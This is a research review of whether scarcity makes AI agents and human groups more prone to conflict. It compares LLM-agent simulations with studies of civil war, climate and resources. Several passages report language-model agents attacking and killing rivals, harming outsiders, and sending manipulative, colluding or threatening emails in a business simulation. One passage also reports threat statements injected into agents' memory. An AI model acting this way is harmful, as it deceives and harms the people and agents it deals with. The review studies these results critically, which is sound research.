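Johnson attributes this to sophisticated agents moving in blocs. At level 5, they usually settle into two opposed groups of three, with one agent on its own. A group of three acting together overloads a resource with two places but fits within one that has four. Forming groups still helps when places are scarce, because it prevents even larger herds. With two places, overload was 11.9 percentage points lower at level 5 than at level 4. When capacity is ample, the groups make overload slightly worse.

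The simplest agents perform well only because the designer sets their probability of trying to exactly the right average. A real device that didn't know the capacity or the number of rivals couldn't follow this rule. The crossover is still useful for predicting congestion, but it doesn't show whether agents would push each other off the resource if they had the means.

### Threat without shortage

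Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, measured hostility but left supply unchanged, the reverse of Johnson. They put 25 language-model agents with different personalities in a virtual town and split them into two arbitrary groups. Over three simulated days, they repeatedly inserted statements into each agent's perceptions and memory. These described the other group as a threat to the agent's safety and resources (a material threat) or to the agent's values and traditions (a symbolic threat). The team ran ten simulations each with material threat, symbolic threat, both and neither.

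Material and symbolic threat both made hostile acts more frequent, but the effect of material threat was about twice as large (0.33 against 0.16 on a logarithmic scale). Adding symbolic threat to material threat made almost no difference. Peaceful contact between the groups in one hour predicted less hostility in the next. Material threat also had the larger effect in 160 further simulations that varied group sizes and segregation.

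This might partly explain the claim, since hostility could follow if a shortage led agents to believe that their rivals threatened their resources. But the experiment starts with that belief and doesn't test whether a shortage would produce it. The material threat also combined losing resources with fear of physical harm, so we can't tell which one affected the agents. In a separate test, the team shifted the model's internal activity directly towards each threat, and the symbolic threat had a somewhat larger effect on hostility, so which threat has the larger effect depends on the method.

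The team used the model Mistral Small because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 did not produce hostile behaviour in preliminary tests. Yet GPT-4o killed its neighbour in most of the Sugarscape trials that had no food. A model can evidently look harmless in one simulated world and dangerous in another, so we should be wary of calling any model peaceful or aggressive in general.

### Drama, role-play, few runs and old models

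The models may simply be continuing a survival drama that the prompts suggest. In the Sugarscape prompt, the researchers tell agents that they can "attack and kill" and that they may die, then ask for their "thoughts and feelings". They found similar behaviour when they used milder words for attacking, but they kept the rest of the prompt. Mohammadi and Yavari make survival each agent's primary goal and warn it not to waste turns on endless negotiation.

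Such wording strongly affected their own results. They added a few lines telling agents that tapping the grid makes them feel guilty and sharing energy makes them feel connected to the group. With supply still scarce, these lines cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's taps from 36.0 to 8.5, far below the 24.7 under abundance with the original prompt. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the same lines had about as much effect as moving from scarcity to abundance. In *The Energy Society*, changing the goal from the agent's own energy to the group's raised one model's donations from zero to 29% of its actions.

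The vending simulation best answers this worry. Li and colleagues found no instructions for or against deception in the prompts they could check, and the agents had only been told to run a profitable business. Misaligned emails still appeared in all 20 simulations, so bad behaviour doesn't need a dramatic prompt. However, the effect of scarcity was harder to determine in this calmer setting.

Role-play is a related but separate problem. The Sugarscape study interprets the effect of the "game" sentence on GPT-4o as a sign that the model's aggression reflected genuine survival instincts. The model could equally have been playing a desperate survivor under one prompt and a sporting player under the other. One agent's message reads like fiction: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The difference may not matter much for safety, since an agent with real tools could do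 real damage while playing a part. But it matters for the claim that scarcity makes agents more prone to conflict, because a familiar story about starvation may be setting off the attacks. An agent short of memory on a real computer, with no mention of death in its instructions, might not react the same way.

The samples are too small to support some conclusions. Every rate in the Sugarscape table is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the normal prompt and one of six with the "game" prompt, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. DECIDE-SIM's ten runs per condition are enough to establish the largest differences, such as the increase for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but not the small ones.

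Developers have also replaced most of these models since, and a rate measured on one version is a poor guide to the next. GPT-4o attacked in most of its trials, while the later GPT-4.1 attacked in none. In the vending simulation, misalignment rates differed far more between versions of one company's models than between companies, and more capable models behaved neither better nor worse.

The missing experiment would be cheap. Mohammadi and Yavari ran 570 simulations for under $30. Someone could take the two-agent Sugarscape trial, vary the food in steps from none to plenty, and run each level a hundred times with and without the "game" sentence. Until then, no result here clearly reverses the claim, and the support for it is indirect:

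| Result under scarcity | Was supply varied? | Harm counted | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o agents killed more and shared less (Sugarscape) | Yes, but other conditions changed too | Attacks on rivals | Weak support |
| Five of 11 models tapped the grid significantly more (DECIDE-SIM) | Yes, three levels | Harm to outsiders | Supports a related claim |
| Three of 11 models tapped it slightly less (DECIDE-SIM) | Yes, three levels | Harm to outsiders | Reverses the related claim, but could be chance |
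| More collisions over jobs (*The Energy Society*) | Yes, two levels | Crowding | None |
| More manipulative emails (Li and colleagues) | Only as it arose during business | Misleading messages | Weak support, if manipulation counts as conflict |
| Slightly less collusion and fewer threats (Li and colleagues) | Only as it arose during business | Collusion and threats | Reverses it, but could be chance |
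| More overload in sophisticated populations (Johnson) | Yes, six levels | Crowding | None |
| No shortage, but material threat raised hostility (Abdurahman and colleagues) | No | Hostile acts | None directly, but suggests a possible mechanism |

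## What scarcity and abundance each do to human conflict

Researchers began asking whether scarcity makes people fight decades before anyone tested the idea on learned agents, and they still disagree. Their evidence covers actual violence over actual goods, though it can't show how a machine will behave. Some of the mechanisms they have proposed, such as the prize effect and the opportunity cost of fighting, also appear in the harvester and contest models.

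### How shortage might lead to violence

The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon is the best-known advocate of the view that scarcity causes conflict. He published his hypotheses in 1991 and revised them in 1994, after a three-year project with thirty researchers from ten countries. His definition of scarcity first covered depletion and environmental damage, and the revision added population growth and unequal access.

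Homer-Dixon found little support for his simplest hypothesis, that countries fight each other for water, farmland or forests. Ten of the twelve twentieth-century resource conflicts on a list he examined concerned oil or minerals. The other two were the 1969 "Soccer War" between El Salvador and Honduras, and the "Cod War" of 1972–73 between Britain and Iceland, which involved very little violence. He suggests that states can turn oil and ore into military power more directly than crops or timber, and that the countries most dependent on renewable resources tend to be too poor to attack their neighbours. Poverty here works much like scarcity in Requejo and Camacho's model, where attackers needed some of the resource to attack.

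Homer-Dixon found much more violence within countries, usually at the end of a long chain of events. Shortages may make people move, for example, and the newcomers may then clash with residents. Bangladesh had only about 0.08 hectares of cropland per person, and the project estimated that migrants from there had added 12 to 17 million people to neighbouring parts of India. In the Indian state of Assam, members of the Lalung tribe accused Bengali migrants of taking the richest farmland. During a bitter 1983 election, Lalung people killed nearly 1,700 Bengalis in five hours in the village of Nellie.

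In the Philippines, a small elite held most of the good lowland. As the population grew, farm work became harder to find and wages fell, so millions of people moved to cities or to steep hillsides, where clearing the land caused severe erosion. Many of these upland farmers and landless labourers supported a communist insurgency. Homer-Dixon calls this process "ecological marginalization".

Thomas Homer-Dixon uses the term "resource capture" for cases in which a powerful group responds to shortage by taking control of what remains. Drought and the prospect of food shortages in the 1970s led governments around the Senegal River to seek money for dams. Land that the dams would irrigate rose sharply in value, and Mauritania's Moorish elite rewrote the law to deprive black Mauritanians of their rights to it. Ethnic violence in 1989 killed several hundred people in Mauritania and Senegal, and Mauritania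 expelled about 70,000 of its black citizens.

Homer-Dixon treats these cases as effects of scarcity, but they involve different incentives. In the Philippines, falling wages reduced what people gave up by rebelling. In the Senegal valley, drought started the chain of events, but the elite seized the land when it was about to become more valuable, which looks like the prize effect. Homer-Dixon also found no clear correlation between poverty and social conflict. People need an opportunity to act on their grievances, and he thinks migrants without political backing are more likely to suffer in silence than to fight.

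The project chose cases that seemed to contain both scarcity and violence, so it could show how scarcity might lead to violence but not how often it does. Statistical comparisons of many countries show a weaker link. *Scarcity and Abundance Revisited*, a literature review by Mildner, Lauster and Wodni (2011), describes a study by Hauge and Ellingsen that linked degraded land to armed conflict and civil war between 1980 and 1992, but linked shortages of forest and fresh water only to the less deadly conflicts. A later study by Theisen also found that degraded land increased the risk of conflict, but that economic factors mattered more.

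### Bad years and poor land

Sudden losses of income provide better evidence for the scarcity view. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004) used variation in rainfall to isolate shocks to economic growth in African countries, and found that civil conflict became more likely when growth fell. Rainfall is useful for this purpose because conflict can reduce growth but doesn't affect rainfall. However, the result is about drops in income rather than poverty, and either can occur without the other.

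Shortage can also lead to violence within a family. In rural Tanzania, Miguel (2005) found that floods and droughts were followed by more murders of elderly women from poor households. Relatives typically accused the women of witchcraft before killing them. One interpretation is that the killers were reducing the number of people to feed. If so, the violence resembles the survival-threshold version of the harvester model more than the apple game, because it depends on whether a household has enough to live on.

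Archaeological evidence covers much longer periods. Allen and colleagues (2016) studied injuries on prehistoric skeletons from central California and found more signs of violence where the land was less productive. This supports a link between chronic scarcity and fighting, although researchers cannot tell from bones why people were injured.

In *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013) gave 120 livestock herders from rich and poor areas of southern Namibia the same choice and compared what they did, which none of the studies above could do. Half the herders lived where the land produced 400 to 800 kilograms of plant growth per hectare, and half where it produced less than 100. Population density was almost the same in both areas, so supply per person was also lower in the poor one. The difference in plant growth came mainly from the soil, so it is unlikely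 that more aggressive people had created the shortage themselves. All the herders belonged to the Nama ethnic group, spoke the same language and lived in the same district.

The team paired the herders anonymously and gave each of them 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage. Each could pay one dollar to destroy five of the partner's. Destroying money earned the herder nothing, and because each pair played only once, it could not deter a later attack. In the poor area, 40% of participants paid to destroy their partner's money, compared with 23% in the richer area.

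The researchers then asked what each person had expected the partner to do. The percentages they report imply these counts of people who destroyed money:

| | Poor area | Richer area |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the partner to destroy theirs | 14 of 15 | 11 of 16 |
| Did not expect this | 10 of 45 | 3 of 44 |
| All participants | 24 of 60 | 14 of 60 |

Nearly the same number of people expected an attack in each area, so the herders in the poor area were apparently not more fearful. They were more willing to do harm whether or not they expected to suffer it. (The team asked about expectations after the decision and didn't reward honest answers, so some people may have claimed to expect an attack to excuse their own.)

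Scarcity did not make the herders less cooperative in general. In a second game, each herder could contribute to a fund that benefited a group of three, and average contributions were 4.73 dollars out of 10 in the poor area and 4.45 in the richer one. The researchers also report no conflicts in the region since an uprising against German colonisers in 1904, so scarcity had not led to violence outside the game. The experiment is good evidence that people living with scarcity may be readier to do small, anonymous harm, but it does not show that scarcity leads to armed conflict.

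Jeon and Mago (2026), surveying similar experiments in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, report a comparable result among Syrian refugees. People in camp districts with fewer facilities were more likely to destroy others' payoffs, especially those of people from other districts. The survey also describes experiments in which people attack without any shortage, simply because they fear being attacked. In one, pairs of players earned money over several rounds, and a player could pay to wipe out the other's earnings and ability to retaliate. Nobody used this option when only one player in the pair had it, but when both had it, the rate of destruction rose to 77.8%, with most of it in the first round. Pairs that got through the first round peacefully were much less likely to attack later.

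### Plenty as a cause of fighting

Other researchers link civil war to valuable resources. Collier and Hoeffler (2004) compared countries and associated dependence on raw material exports with a higher risk of civil war. Diamonds, timber and stolen oil can attract fighters by making them rich and can pay for weapons and recruits. A resource is "lootable" if an armed group can seize and sell it without running a complicated industry. According to Mildner and colleagues, however, later researchers argued that economic incentives start some conflicts but only add to existing causes in others.

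Forests illustrate this dispute. *The Many Faces of Environmental Security* (Selby, Daoust and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that timber sales financed armed groups or armies in Sierra Leone, Myanmar and Colombia. But it also cites research finding that abundant forest makes conflict neither more likely nor longer. Timber can evidently keep some wars going even if heavily forested countries don't have more wars overall.

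Water in the West Bank has served as evidence for both sides. Homer-Dixon describes it as scarce for the Palestinians. Israel limited the wells they could drill and how much they could pump, and Israeli settlers there used about four times as much water per person. He concludes that water scarcity contributed to the grievances behind the intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, in both the West Bank and Gaza. Selby and colleagues point out that the West Bank has relatively abundant water, and that its water has long been a source of violence while Gaza's much scarcer water has not. The disagreement is partly about what counts as scarcity, because water can be plentiful in a territory but scarce for people who are kept from using it. The violence would then look like an effect of abundance if researchers compared total supply, and an effect of scarcity if they compared supply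 per person in each group.

Rain can encourage fighting as well. Witsenburg and Adano (2009) found that livestock raiding in northern Kenya was more violent in wet periods than in dry ones, which counts against desperation during drought as the main motive. Raiders may have more to gain when it rains, because healthy animals are worth more than starving ones and can walk further after being stolen. Drought may also make herders more dependent on access to each other's wells and pasture, which gives them a reason to keep the peace.

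Hendrix and Salehyan linked social conflict across Africa to unusually wet years as well as unusually dry ones. Neither "scarcity causes conflict" nor "abundance causes conflict" describes this pattern well. A very wet year may give herders good pasture, and so more to fight over, while floods destroy farmers' income. Miguel's Tanzanian study also found more killings after floods and droughts, both of which reduced the harvest. Rainfall is therefore an unreliable measure of how much people have.

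### Coffee and oil in Colombia

*Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2009 draft; published 2013) can explain how poverty in some places and wealth in others could both increase violence. It examines the civil war in Colombia, where left-wing guerrillas were fighting the government and right-wing paramilitaries. Its records cover about 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005 and come from newspapers and from Catholic priests in remote areas.

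Dube and Vargas used world prices because these change for reasons that have little to do with fighting in a particular Colombian town. *Resource curse in reverse*, another of their papers, explains that coffee prices fell largely because Brazil and Vietnam were producing more. They tested whether violence changed more in municipalities that grew a lot of coffee than in those that grew none when prices changed, and made the same comparison for oil. Comparing each municipality with itself over time removes the effect of permanent differences between places, such as mountains or a history of rebellion.

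Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. The draft estimates that this led to 4% more guerrilla attacks, 7% more paramilitary attacks, 8% more clashes and 6% more casualties in the average coffee municipality, relative to places without coffee. As oil prices rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks increased by an additional 13% in the average oil-producing municipality and by an additional 27% in the average one crossed by oil pipelines.

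Both results follow from the choice between working and stealing in Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model. Dube and Vargas (2007), in an earlier draft, adapted that model to armed groups that steal from local governments. If L people work as fighters and together steal a share s(L) of local government revenue R, each gets an equal part of the takings. People keep joining until a fighter earns the same as an ordinary worker, whose wage is w:

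s(L) · R / L = w.

Each additional fighter increases the stolen share by less than the one before. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the share is √L/20, revenue is 1,000 and the wage is 10. There will then be 25 fighters, who steal a quarter of the revenue and get 10 each. These are the effects of changing the wage and the revenue:

| Change | Revenue | Wage | Fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | 25 |
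| Coffee price falls | 1,000 | 8 | 39 |
| Oil price rises | 1,250 | 10 | 39 |
| Revenue and wage rise together | 1,250 | 12.5 | 25 |

The number of fighters depends only on revenue divided by the wage. A fall in the coffee price raises this ratio by lowering the wage, and a rise in the oil price raises it by adding revenue. The two prices have opposite effects because coffee needs many workers and oil needs few. Workers must pick Colombian coffee by hand, and in 1998 coffee provided more than a third of the country's agricultural jobs, so its price had a large effect on rural earnings. A fixed share of oil's value goes to the local government as royalties, which paramilitaries could take by corrupting or threatening officials. In one case, the mayors of six oil municipalities gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of their towns' budgets.

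The data fit this explanation. In the 2007 draft, when the coffee price dropped, wages fell in coffee areas but tax revenue did not change. When the oil price rose, government revenue increased in oil areas but wages did not change relative to other places. The 2009 draft reports the same contrast for other exports. Violence fell in areas that produced sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco when those exports became more valuable, and rose in areas that produced coal and gold when the value of those exports increased.

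Dube and Vargas also considered whether farmers had replaced their coffee with coca, the crop used to make cocaine, but satellite images showed no extra coca planting in coffee areas. Weaker policing can't easily explain the violence either, because government attacks on armed groups increased in both coffee and oil areas. Nelson (2023) further supports the opportunity cost explanation. That study examined how changes in coffee income affected different Colombian rebel groups and found no support for grievance as an alternative.

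An oil boom can also give armed groups a reason to seek political power. *Do Natural Resources Influence Who Comes to Power, and How?* (Carreri and Dube, 2017) found that when oil prices rose, politicians linked to the paramilitaries won office more often in oil-producing municipalities. Paramilitary violence increased there too, and fewer candidates ran. The paramilitaries stood to gain both the revenue and the power to decide how it was spent.

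The study varied the wage people would give up by fighting and the amount they could steal. These may be better variables to measure than supply, because supply can change either or both. It would be misleading to call coffee the scarcity case and oil the abundance case, since coffee growers became poorer because the world had more coffee, and a higher oil price does not put more oil in the ground.

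The effects are also fairly small. Coffee lost two-thirds of its value, yet each measure of violence rose by less than a tenth. Colombia had been at war since the 1960s, so the study concerns where and when an existing war got worse. We can't infer from it whether a fall in wages would start a war in a peaceful country.

### Fear of the next disaster

People may respond differently to a shortage they fear than to one they already live with. Ember and Ember attributed the link between natural disasters and war to fear of unpredictable shortage rather than chronic shortage. People who know that every year will be lean can plan for it by keeping fewer animals, living further apart or trading. An unpredictable drought or flood is harder to plan for, so people who fear one may raid their neighbours while food is still plentiful.

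Chassang and Padró i Miguel's argument, by contrast, is about fighting during the bad year itself. If Ember and Ember are right, a researcher who compared violence only with the current harvest could mistakenly conclude that abundance caused the war. The researcher would also need to record how much harvests had varied over many years.

### What recent reviews conclude

Selby and colleagues are the most sceptical about scarcity. They review research on climate, water, forests, biodiversity and pollution, and conclude that evidence linking changes in any of these to violent conflict is thin, uncertain or contradictory. They find explanations based on scarcity especially unconvincing and see much stronger evidence for explanations based on abundance.

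Studies of rainfall and conflict disagree. Some link conflict to low rainfall, some link it to high rainfall, some find less conflict when rainfall is high, and some find no meaningful relationship. Even researchers who consider climate a risk factor for conflict have ranked it fourteenth of sixteen factors and rated it the most uncertain.

The review makes a better case against a general law linking scarcity to conflict than for one linking abundance to conflict. Its strongest evidence for the abundance link concerns water and forests, but it acknowledges that the overall relationship between forests and conflict is questionable. It also leaves out the large literature on conflict minerals, which might have supported its conclusion about abundance.

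Selby and colleagues found much more evidence of violence when governments or companies took control of resources, for example by building dams or removing people from protected forests. In 2016, the authorities in Côte d'Ivoire forcibly evicted more than 25,000 people from a national park and burned entire settlements. These people lost access to the forest even though the amount of forest had not suddenly changed.

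The experiments that Jeon and Mago survey, including those with the herders and the refugees, give more support to the scarcity view. They need not contradict Selby and colleagues, because a person may become more willing to harm a stranger for a few dollars without joining an armed group, which also requires weapons, leaders and some prospect of success. Scarcity could therefore affect what individuals are willing to do more reliably than it affects whether wars break out.

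### What could have a counterpart in learned agents

The mechanism behind the Colombian results is the best candidate to carry over to learned agents. An agent that can gain reward either by working or by taking from others faces the same choice as the coffee worker, and training should favour whichever yields more. Gathering could not separate the two incentives, because apples were the reward for both. A better test would add a store of points that only one agent can hold at a time and that a rival can capture by tagging the holder. If the Colombian mechanism carries over, agents should attack less when apples grow faster and more when the store gets larger. Increasing both together might leave the rate of attacks unchanged.

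Fear of attack also has a counterpart in the payoff tables for Gathering. Researchers could easily repeat the human first-strike experiment with learned agents by giving the beam to one of them or to both.

Agents could learn to fear a future disaster, but only in a more complex world than Gathering. They would need to be able to store food and be harmed when it ran out, and their training would have to include enough disasters for them to learn to prepare. A language model might prepare without that experience because its training text describes people doing so.

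The Namibian result is harder to apply to learned agents. An agent whose reward is the money it keeps would lose a dollar by destroying its partner's money, whatever the partner did, so training should teach it not to. But if its reward were its lead over its partner, paying one dollar to destroy five would increase its reward by four. Scarcity alone would not produce spite in a reinforcement learner, but a developer could produce it by rewarding agents for outscoring each other. Language models could also have learned spite from human writing.

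The Namibian experiment's design is more useful here than its result. The team had people from rich and poor surroundings play the same game for the same stakes, which is half of the test proposed earlier for separating learned habits from responses to current supply.

Group conflict over migration has at best a partial counterpart among learned agents. Jeon and Mago conclude that strong identities, such as ethnicity or political party, can make people more destructive towards outsiders, while arbitrary groups formed in a laboratory do not. Abdurahman and colleagues produced hostility between arbitrary groups of language-model agents, but only after repeatedly telling the agents that the other group was a threat. Two agents gathering apples have no strong group identity that a shortage could intensify.

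Some human responses depend on having a body. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which extreme heat made people more destructive, and researchers often use human physiology to explain why violence increases in hot weather. Hunger may also make people more irritable. For a reinforcement learner, a shortage of apples only means less reward. Any part of the link between drought and human violence that comes from heat, hunger or exhaustion therefore gives us no reason to expect the same link in machines.

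## Checking whether the measurement produced the result

Researchers who study the same wars often disagree because they choose different cases, count different events as conflict, or control for different variables. Anyone who tests whether scarcity makes learned agents more prone to conflict has to make similar choices, and each can create or hide an effect.

### Cases with both scarcity and violence

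Homer-Dixon's University of Toronto project picked cases in which scarcity and violence had both occurred. Those cases alone can't show whether scarcity makes violence more likely. Suppose 100 districts are short of farmland and 100 are not, and fighting breaks out in ten of each. Shortage then makes no difference to the risk. But a researcher who studies only districts with both shortage and fighting would find ten conflicts that followed a shortage, and would miss the 90 districts that ran short and stayed peaceful.

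*The Evolution of Environment-Conflict Research* (Deligiannis, 2010) explains that the group chose its cases this way on purpose. The group thought it futile to control for every other cause in systems where people and their environment affect each other. Instead it used process tracing, following a case step by step to see whether each event led to the next. It asked whether environmental change can cause conflict and, if so, how, which is a narrower question than what causes civil conflict. This defence is reasonable, and a proposed chain of events can fail this kind of test, for example if the migrants arrived before the land ran short. But Selby and colleagues report the criticism that process tracing can't establish how much each cause mattered.

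The definition of scarcity also affected the result. Homer-Dixon counted unequal access as a form of scarcity, but the political scientist Nils Petter Gleditsch would leave it out. Deligiannis writes that comparisons across countries that include only supply and demand have found that scarcity has a weak influence on conflict compared with political and economic factors, though their environmental data are crude.

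A recording of two agents shooting at each other over the last apple is a similar case. But with agents, an experimenter can save the game just before the first shot, add apples, and run it again many times. If the agents shoot just as often with the extra apples as without them, the shortage at that moment did not cause the shooting.

Experimenters can also select agents for their hostility. Abdurahman and colleagues left out two models that had stayed peaceful in preliminary tests. This made sense for studying what increases hostility, but their results can't show how common hostility is among language models.

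### Places that are easy to study

A 2018 survey in *Nature Climate Change* examined which places research on climate and conflict covers. Hendrix, who peer-reviewed the survey, describes its findings in *The Sophomore Curse*. The survey found that researchers had concentrated on countries with many battle deaths rather than those under the most acute climatic stress. It also found a "streetlight effect", meaning that researchers tend to work where it is convenient, such as in politically open former British colonies where they can speak the language. It concluded that the literature overstates the link between climate and conflict.

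Levy (2018), in *Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate-conflict claims*, argues that this conclusion does not follow. A more representative set of countries might show a stronger link, and Levy says that correcting this kind of bias usually strengthens estimates. If nearly every case in a sample is violent, there is little variation in violence for climate to explain. Levy also notes that two papers the survey cited as examples of biased selection had found little or no role for climate. Hendrix adds that statistical studies normally include peaceful years in the same countries, so the objection applies mainly to case studies.

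The estimated size of the sampling bias also depended on how researchers measured scholarly attention. In *Reassessing Sampling Bias in Climate-Conflict Research*, Hendrix and Poinsatte (2019) measured it with Google Scholar searches of leading journals. They found weaker evidence that researchers favour violent countries and stronger evidence of a streetlight effect. Contrary to the survey, they also found that countries more exposed to climate stress received more attention.

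Researchers who study agents also tend to use small grids, pairs of players and cheap models because these are easier to study. This doesn't necessarily exaggerate the effect of scarcity, and could even understate it if the agents in small experiments are too clumsy to fight. But we don't know whether the results hold for larger groups or more capable agents.

### Hot years and African wars

The best-documented dispute over method began in 2009, when a team led by Marshall Burke reported that civil war in sub-Saharan Africa had been more common in unusually warm years between 1981 and 2002. The result bears indirectly on the scarcity view, because heat can ruin harvests. In *Climate Not to Blame for African Civil Wars*, Buhaug (2010) tried other statistical models and other measures of heat, drought and war. He concluded that climate variability predicts armed conflict poorly, and that ethnic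 exclusion, weak economies and the end of the Cold War system explain these wars better.

Burke's team used a version of this model:

conflictᵢₜ = β · climateᵢₜ + μᵢ + θₜ + εᵢₜ

In this equation, i is a country, t is a year, β is the effect of climate, and ε is everything the model leaves out. The constant μᵢ, called a fixed effect, absorbs permanent differences between countries, and θₜ absorbs changes over time that affect every country (Burke's team used a steady trend for each country instead). With the fixed effects in place, the model compares Nigeria in a hot year with Nigeria in a cooler one, rather than with a cooler country such as Norway.

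Buhaug dropped the fixed effects in some of his models. Burke, Dykema and colleagues (2010) object in their reply, *Climate and Civil War*, that hotter countries are also poorer and less democratic on average, so without fixed effects the influence of poverty can look like that of heat. In other models, Buhaug controlled for the previous year's income. They object to this because heat may cause war by lowering incomes. Suppose a hot year cuts incomes by a tenth, and this raises the chance of war from 10% to 12%. If we compare only years with equal incomes, hot and cool years have the same chance of war, and heat appears harmless. Economists call this mistake a "bad control".

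The two sides also counted wars differently. A war might kill 400 people in its first year, then 1,500, 900 and 1,200 in the next three. Burke's team counted each year with more than 1,000 battle deaths, so it would record war in the second and fourth years. Buhaug preferred to count the outbreak of any conflict that eventually reaches 1,000 deaths, which would record only the first year. With a threshold of 25 deaths a year, another common choice, all four years count. If only the second and fourth years were hot, war would match heat perfectly under the first method but not under the other two.

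Burke and colleagues reran their model with several of these changes:

| Change to the model | Link between heat and war |
|---|---|
| Buhaug's climate data, with fixed effects kept | About twice as strong, with over 10% more risk per extra degree Celsius |
| Other ways of handling trends over time | Similar |
| Outbreaks of large wars, instead of years of large war | Similar |
| All conflicts with at least 25 deaths | Weaker |
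| 2003–2008 instead of 1981–2002 | Not distinguishable from zero |

They regard small wars and the later period as separate questions, not as failed checks of the original result. Africa had changed a great deal by then, with income per person growing about six times as fast in 2003–2008 as in the earlier period. The argument is fair, but it would be more convincing if they had said beforehand which wars and years their claim covered, because researchers can make the same argument about almost any check that fails.

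*Reconciling disagreement over climate–conflict results in Africa* also argues that Buhaug did not correctly test whether his results differed from the original ones. Suppose one study estimates an effect of 4 and another an effect of 2, each with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 1.5. By the usual convention, only the first is significant, yet the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance. Using the correct tests, the paper found nothing in Buhaug's results that rejected the original finding. On the whole, Burke's team has the stronger argument about large wars before 2003, but its own checks show that the finding is narrow.

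### Sixty studies and two verdicts

*Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) widened the dispute by bringing together 60 studies of violence ranging from assault to civil war. It included only studies that compared a population with itself over time, rejected results that relied on bad controls, and reanalysed some data to fit the model above. For each standard deviation of extra warmth or more extreme rainfall, the median estimates were 4% more violence between individuals and 14% more between groups.

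In the 26-author comment *One effect to rule them all?*, Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues (2014) traced the unusual agreement among the studies to how the meta-analysis had selected and combined them. When they changed the sample and some of the assumptions, they found the research on climate and conflict "mixed and inconclusive". In *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, an update with a far larger sample, Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) again linked extreme climate to conflict, but found smaller average effects.

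There are good reasons to compare each place only with itself. The averaging is harder to defend for a question about scarcity, because heat may lead to an assault by making people irritable and to a civil war by ruining crops, and only the ruined crops involve a shortage.

Hsiang and colleagues also suggest asking whether an estimated effect is large, whether the study can rule out an effect of zero, and, if it can't, whether it can at least rule out a large effect. Many researchers ask only whether a study can rule out zero, and so treat a null result from a small, noisy study as evidence that there is no effect.

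### 922 estimates of resources and conflict

*Natural Resources and Conflict*, a meta-analysis by Vesco and colleagues, examines resources directly. It uses 922 estimates from 41 papers on violence within countries, 838 about abundance and only 84 about scarcity. Among the papers that did not cover the whole world, 85% focused on Africa.

The team compared t-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. Values above about 2 or below about -2 count as significant, and positive values mean more conflict. The median was 1.13 for abundance and 0.20 for scarcity, so the typical estimate was not significant in either group. Of the 343 significant abundance estimates, at least a quarter linked abundance to less conflict.

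The team then tested which features of a study went with stronger or weaker results. These are some of the associations for abundance:

| Choice made in the study | Finding that abundance raises conflict |
|---|---|
| Counts conflicts from 25 deaths a year | Weaker |
| Measures how intense conflict is, instead of whether it breaks out | Weaker |
| Measures the resource as a stock | Weaker |
| Uses logistic regression | Weaker |
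| Includes a fixed effect for each location | Stronger |
| Controls for ethnic or religious divisions | Stronger |

Many studies measure a country's resources by raw-material exports as a share of the economy, rather than by the stock itself, such as the oil in the ground. A war that closes factories can raise this share without adding any oil, so violence may make a country look resource-rich. In the commons game, the number of apples left on the map has the same flaw as a measure of supply, because frequent tagging leaves more apples unpicked.

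The result also depended on the kind of resource. Abundant minerals and drugs were associated with more conflict in every version of the analysis, although in the fullest version the association was significant only by a lenient standard. Scarce land was associated with more conflict but scarce water with less, so a study that combined them into one index of scarcity might find no effect because the two cancel out.

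We should treat the associations in the table cautiously. The fullest version of the analysis includes 24 study features from just 41 papers, so a few papers may account for some of the results. When the team added other features, the coefficient for controlling for climate changed from −6.2 to +3.7. The team thinks this may be because the features overlap. It also suggests that publication bias (the tendency of journals to favour significant results) explains the general link between abundance and conflict. It cites a significant constant term as evidence, but that term is not significant in the fullest version (10.5, with a standard error of 11.3).

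### Counting shots between agents

The firing rate that Leibo and colleagues reported for Gathering includes every shot, even those that came nowhere near the rival. If the team left the agents' random exploration on while counting, that alone would produce about 1.25 shots per 100 steps, because a tenth of all actions would be random and an eighth of those would be shots.

Idle firing is a bigger problem, because scarcity could increase it. When apples are plentiful, an agent that fires loses time it could have spent picking, so training discourages pointless shots. When apples are scarce, an agent often has nothing to pick and loses almost nothing by firing. Shots could then become more common in the poor world even if no agent ever aimed at another.

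This is unlikely to explain the whole Gathering result. The agents also fired more when removals lasted longer, and a longer removal does not make an idle shot more useful. But the published firing rates don't separate idle shots from aggressive ones. The simplest check would be to train some agents with a beam that has no effect. If they also fire more when apples are scarce, that part of the increase is not aggression.

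Counting only hits, as the peace measure in the commons game does, avoids idle firing but can mistake better aim for more aggression.

The choice of denominator can matter as much as the choice of what to count. In this invented example, three groups share the same total supply of apples, and an encounter is any moment when a rival comes within range. The largest group strips the map, which ends its episode early:

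| | 5 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the episode | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Encounters | 200 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Attacks | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Attacks per 100 steps | 5 | 8 | **20** |
| Attacks per encounter | 0.25 | **0.32** | 0.10 |
| Attacks per agent | **10** | 8 | 5 |

Supply per agent falls from left to right. Fighting appears to increase with scarcity when measured per step and to decrease when measured per agent. The rate per encounter is highest in the middle group. When we divide by both agents and steps, the three groups hardly differ, with 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0 attacks per agent per 100 steps.

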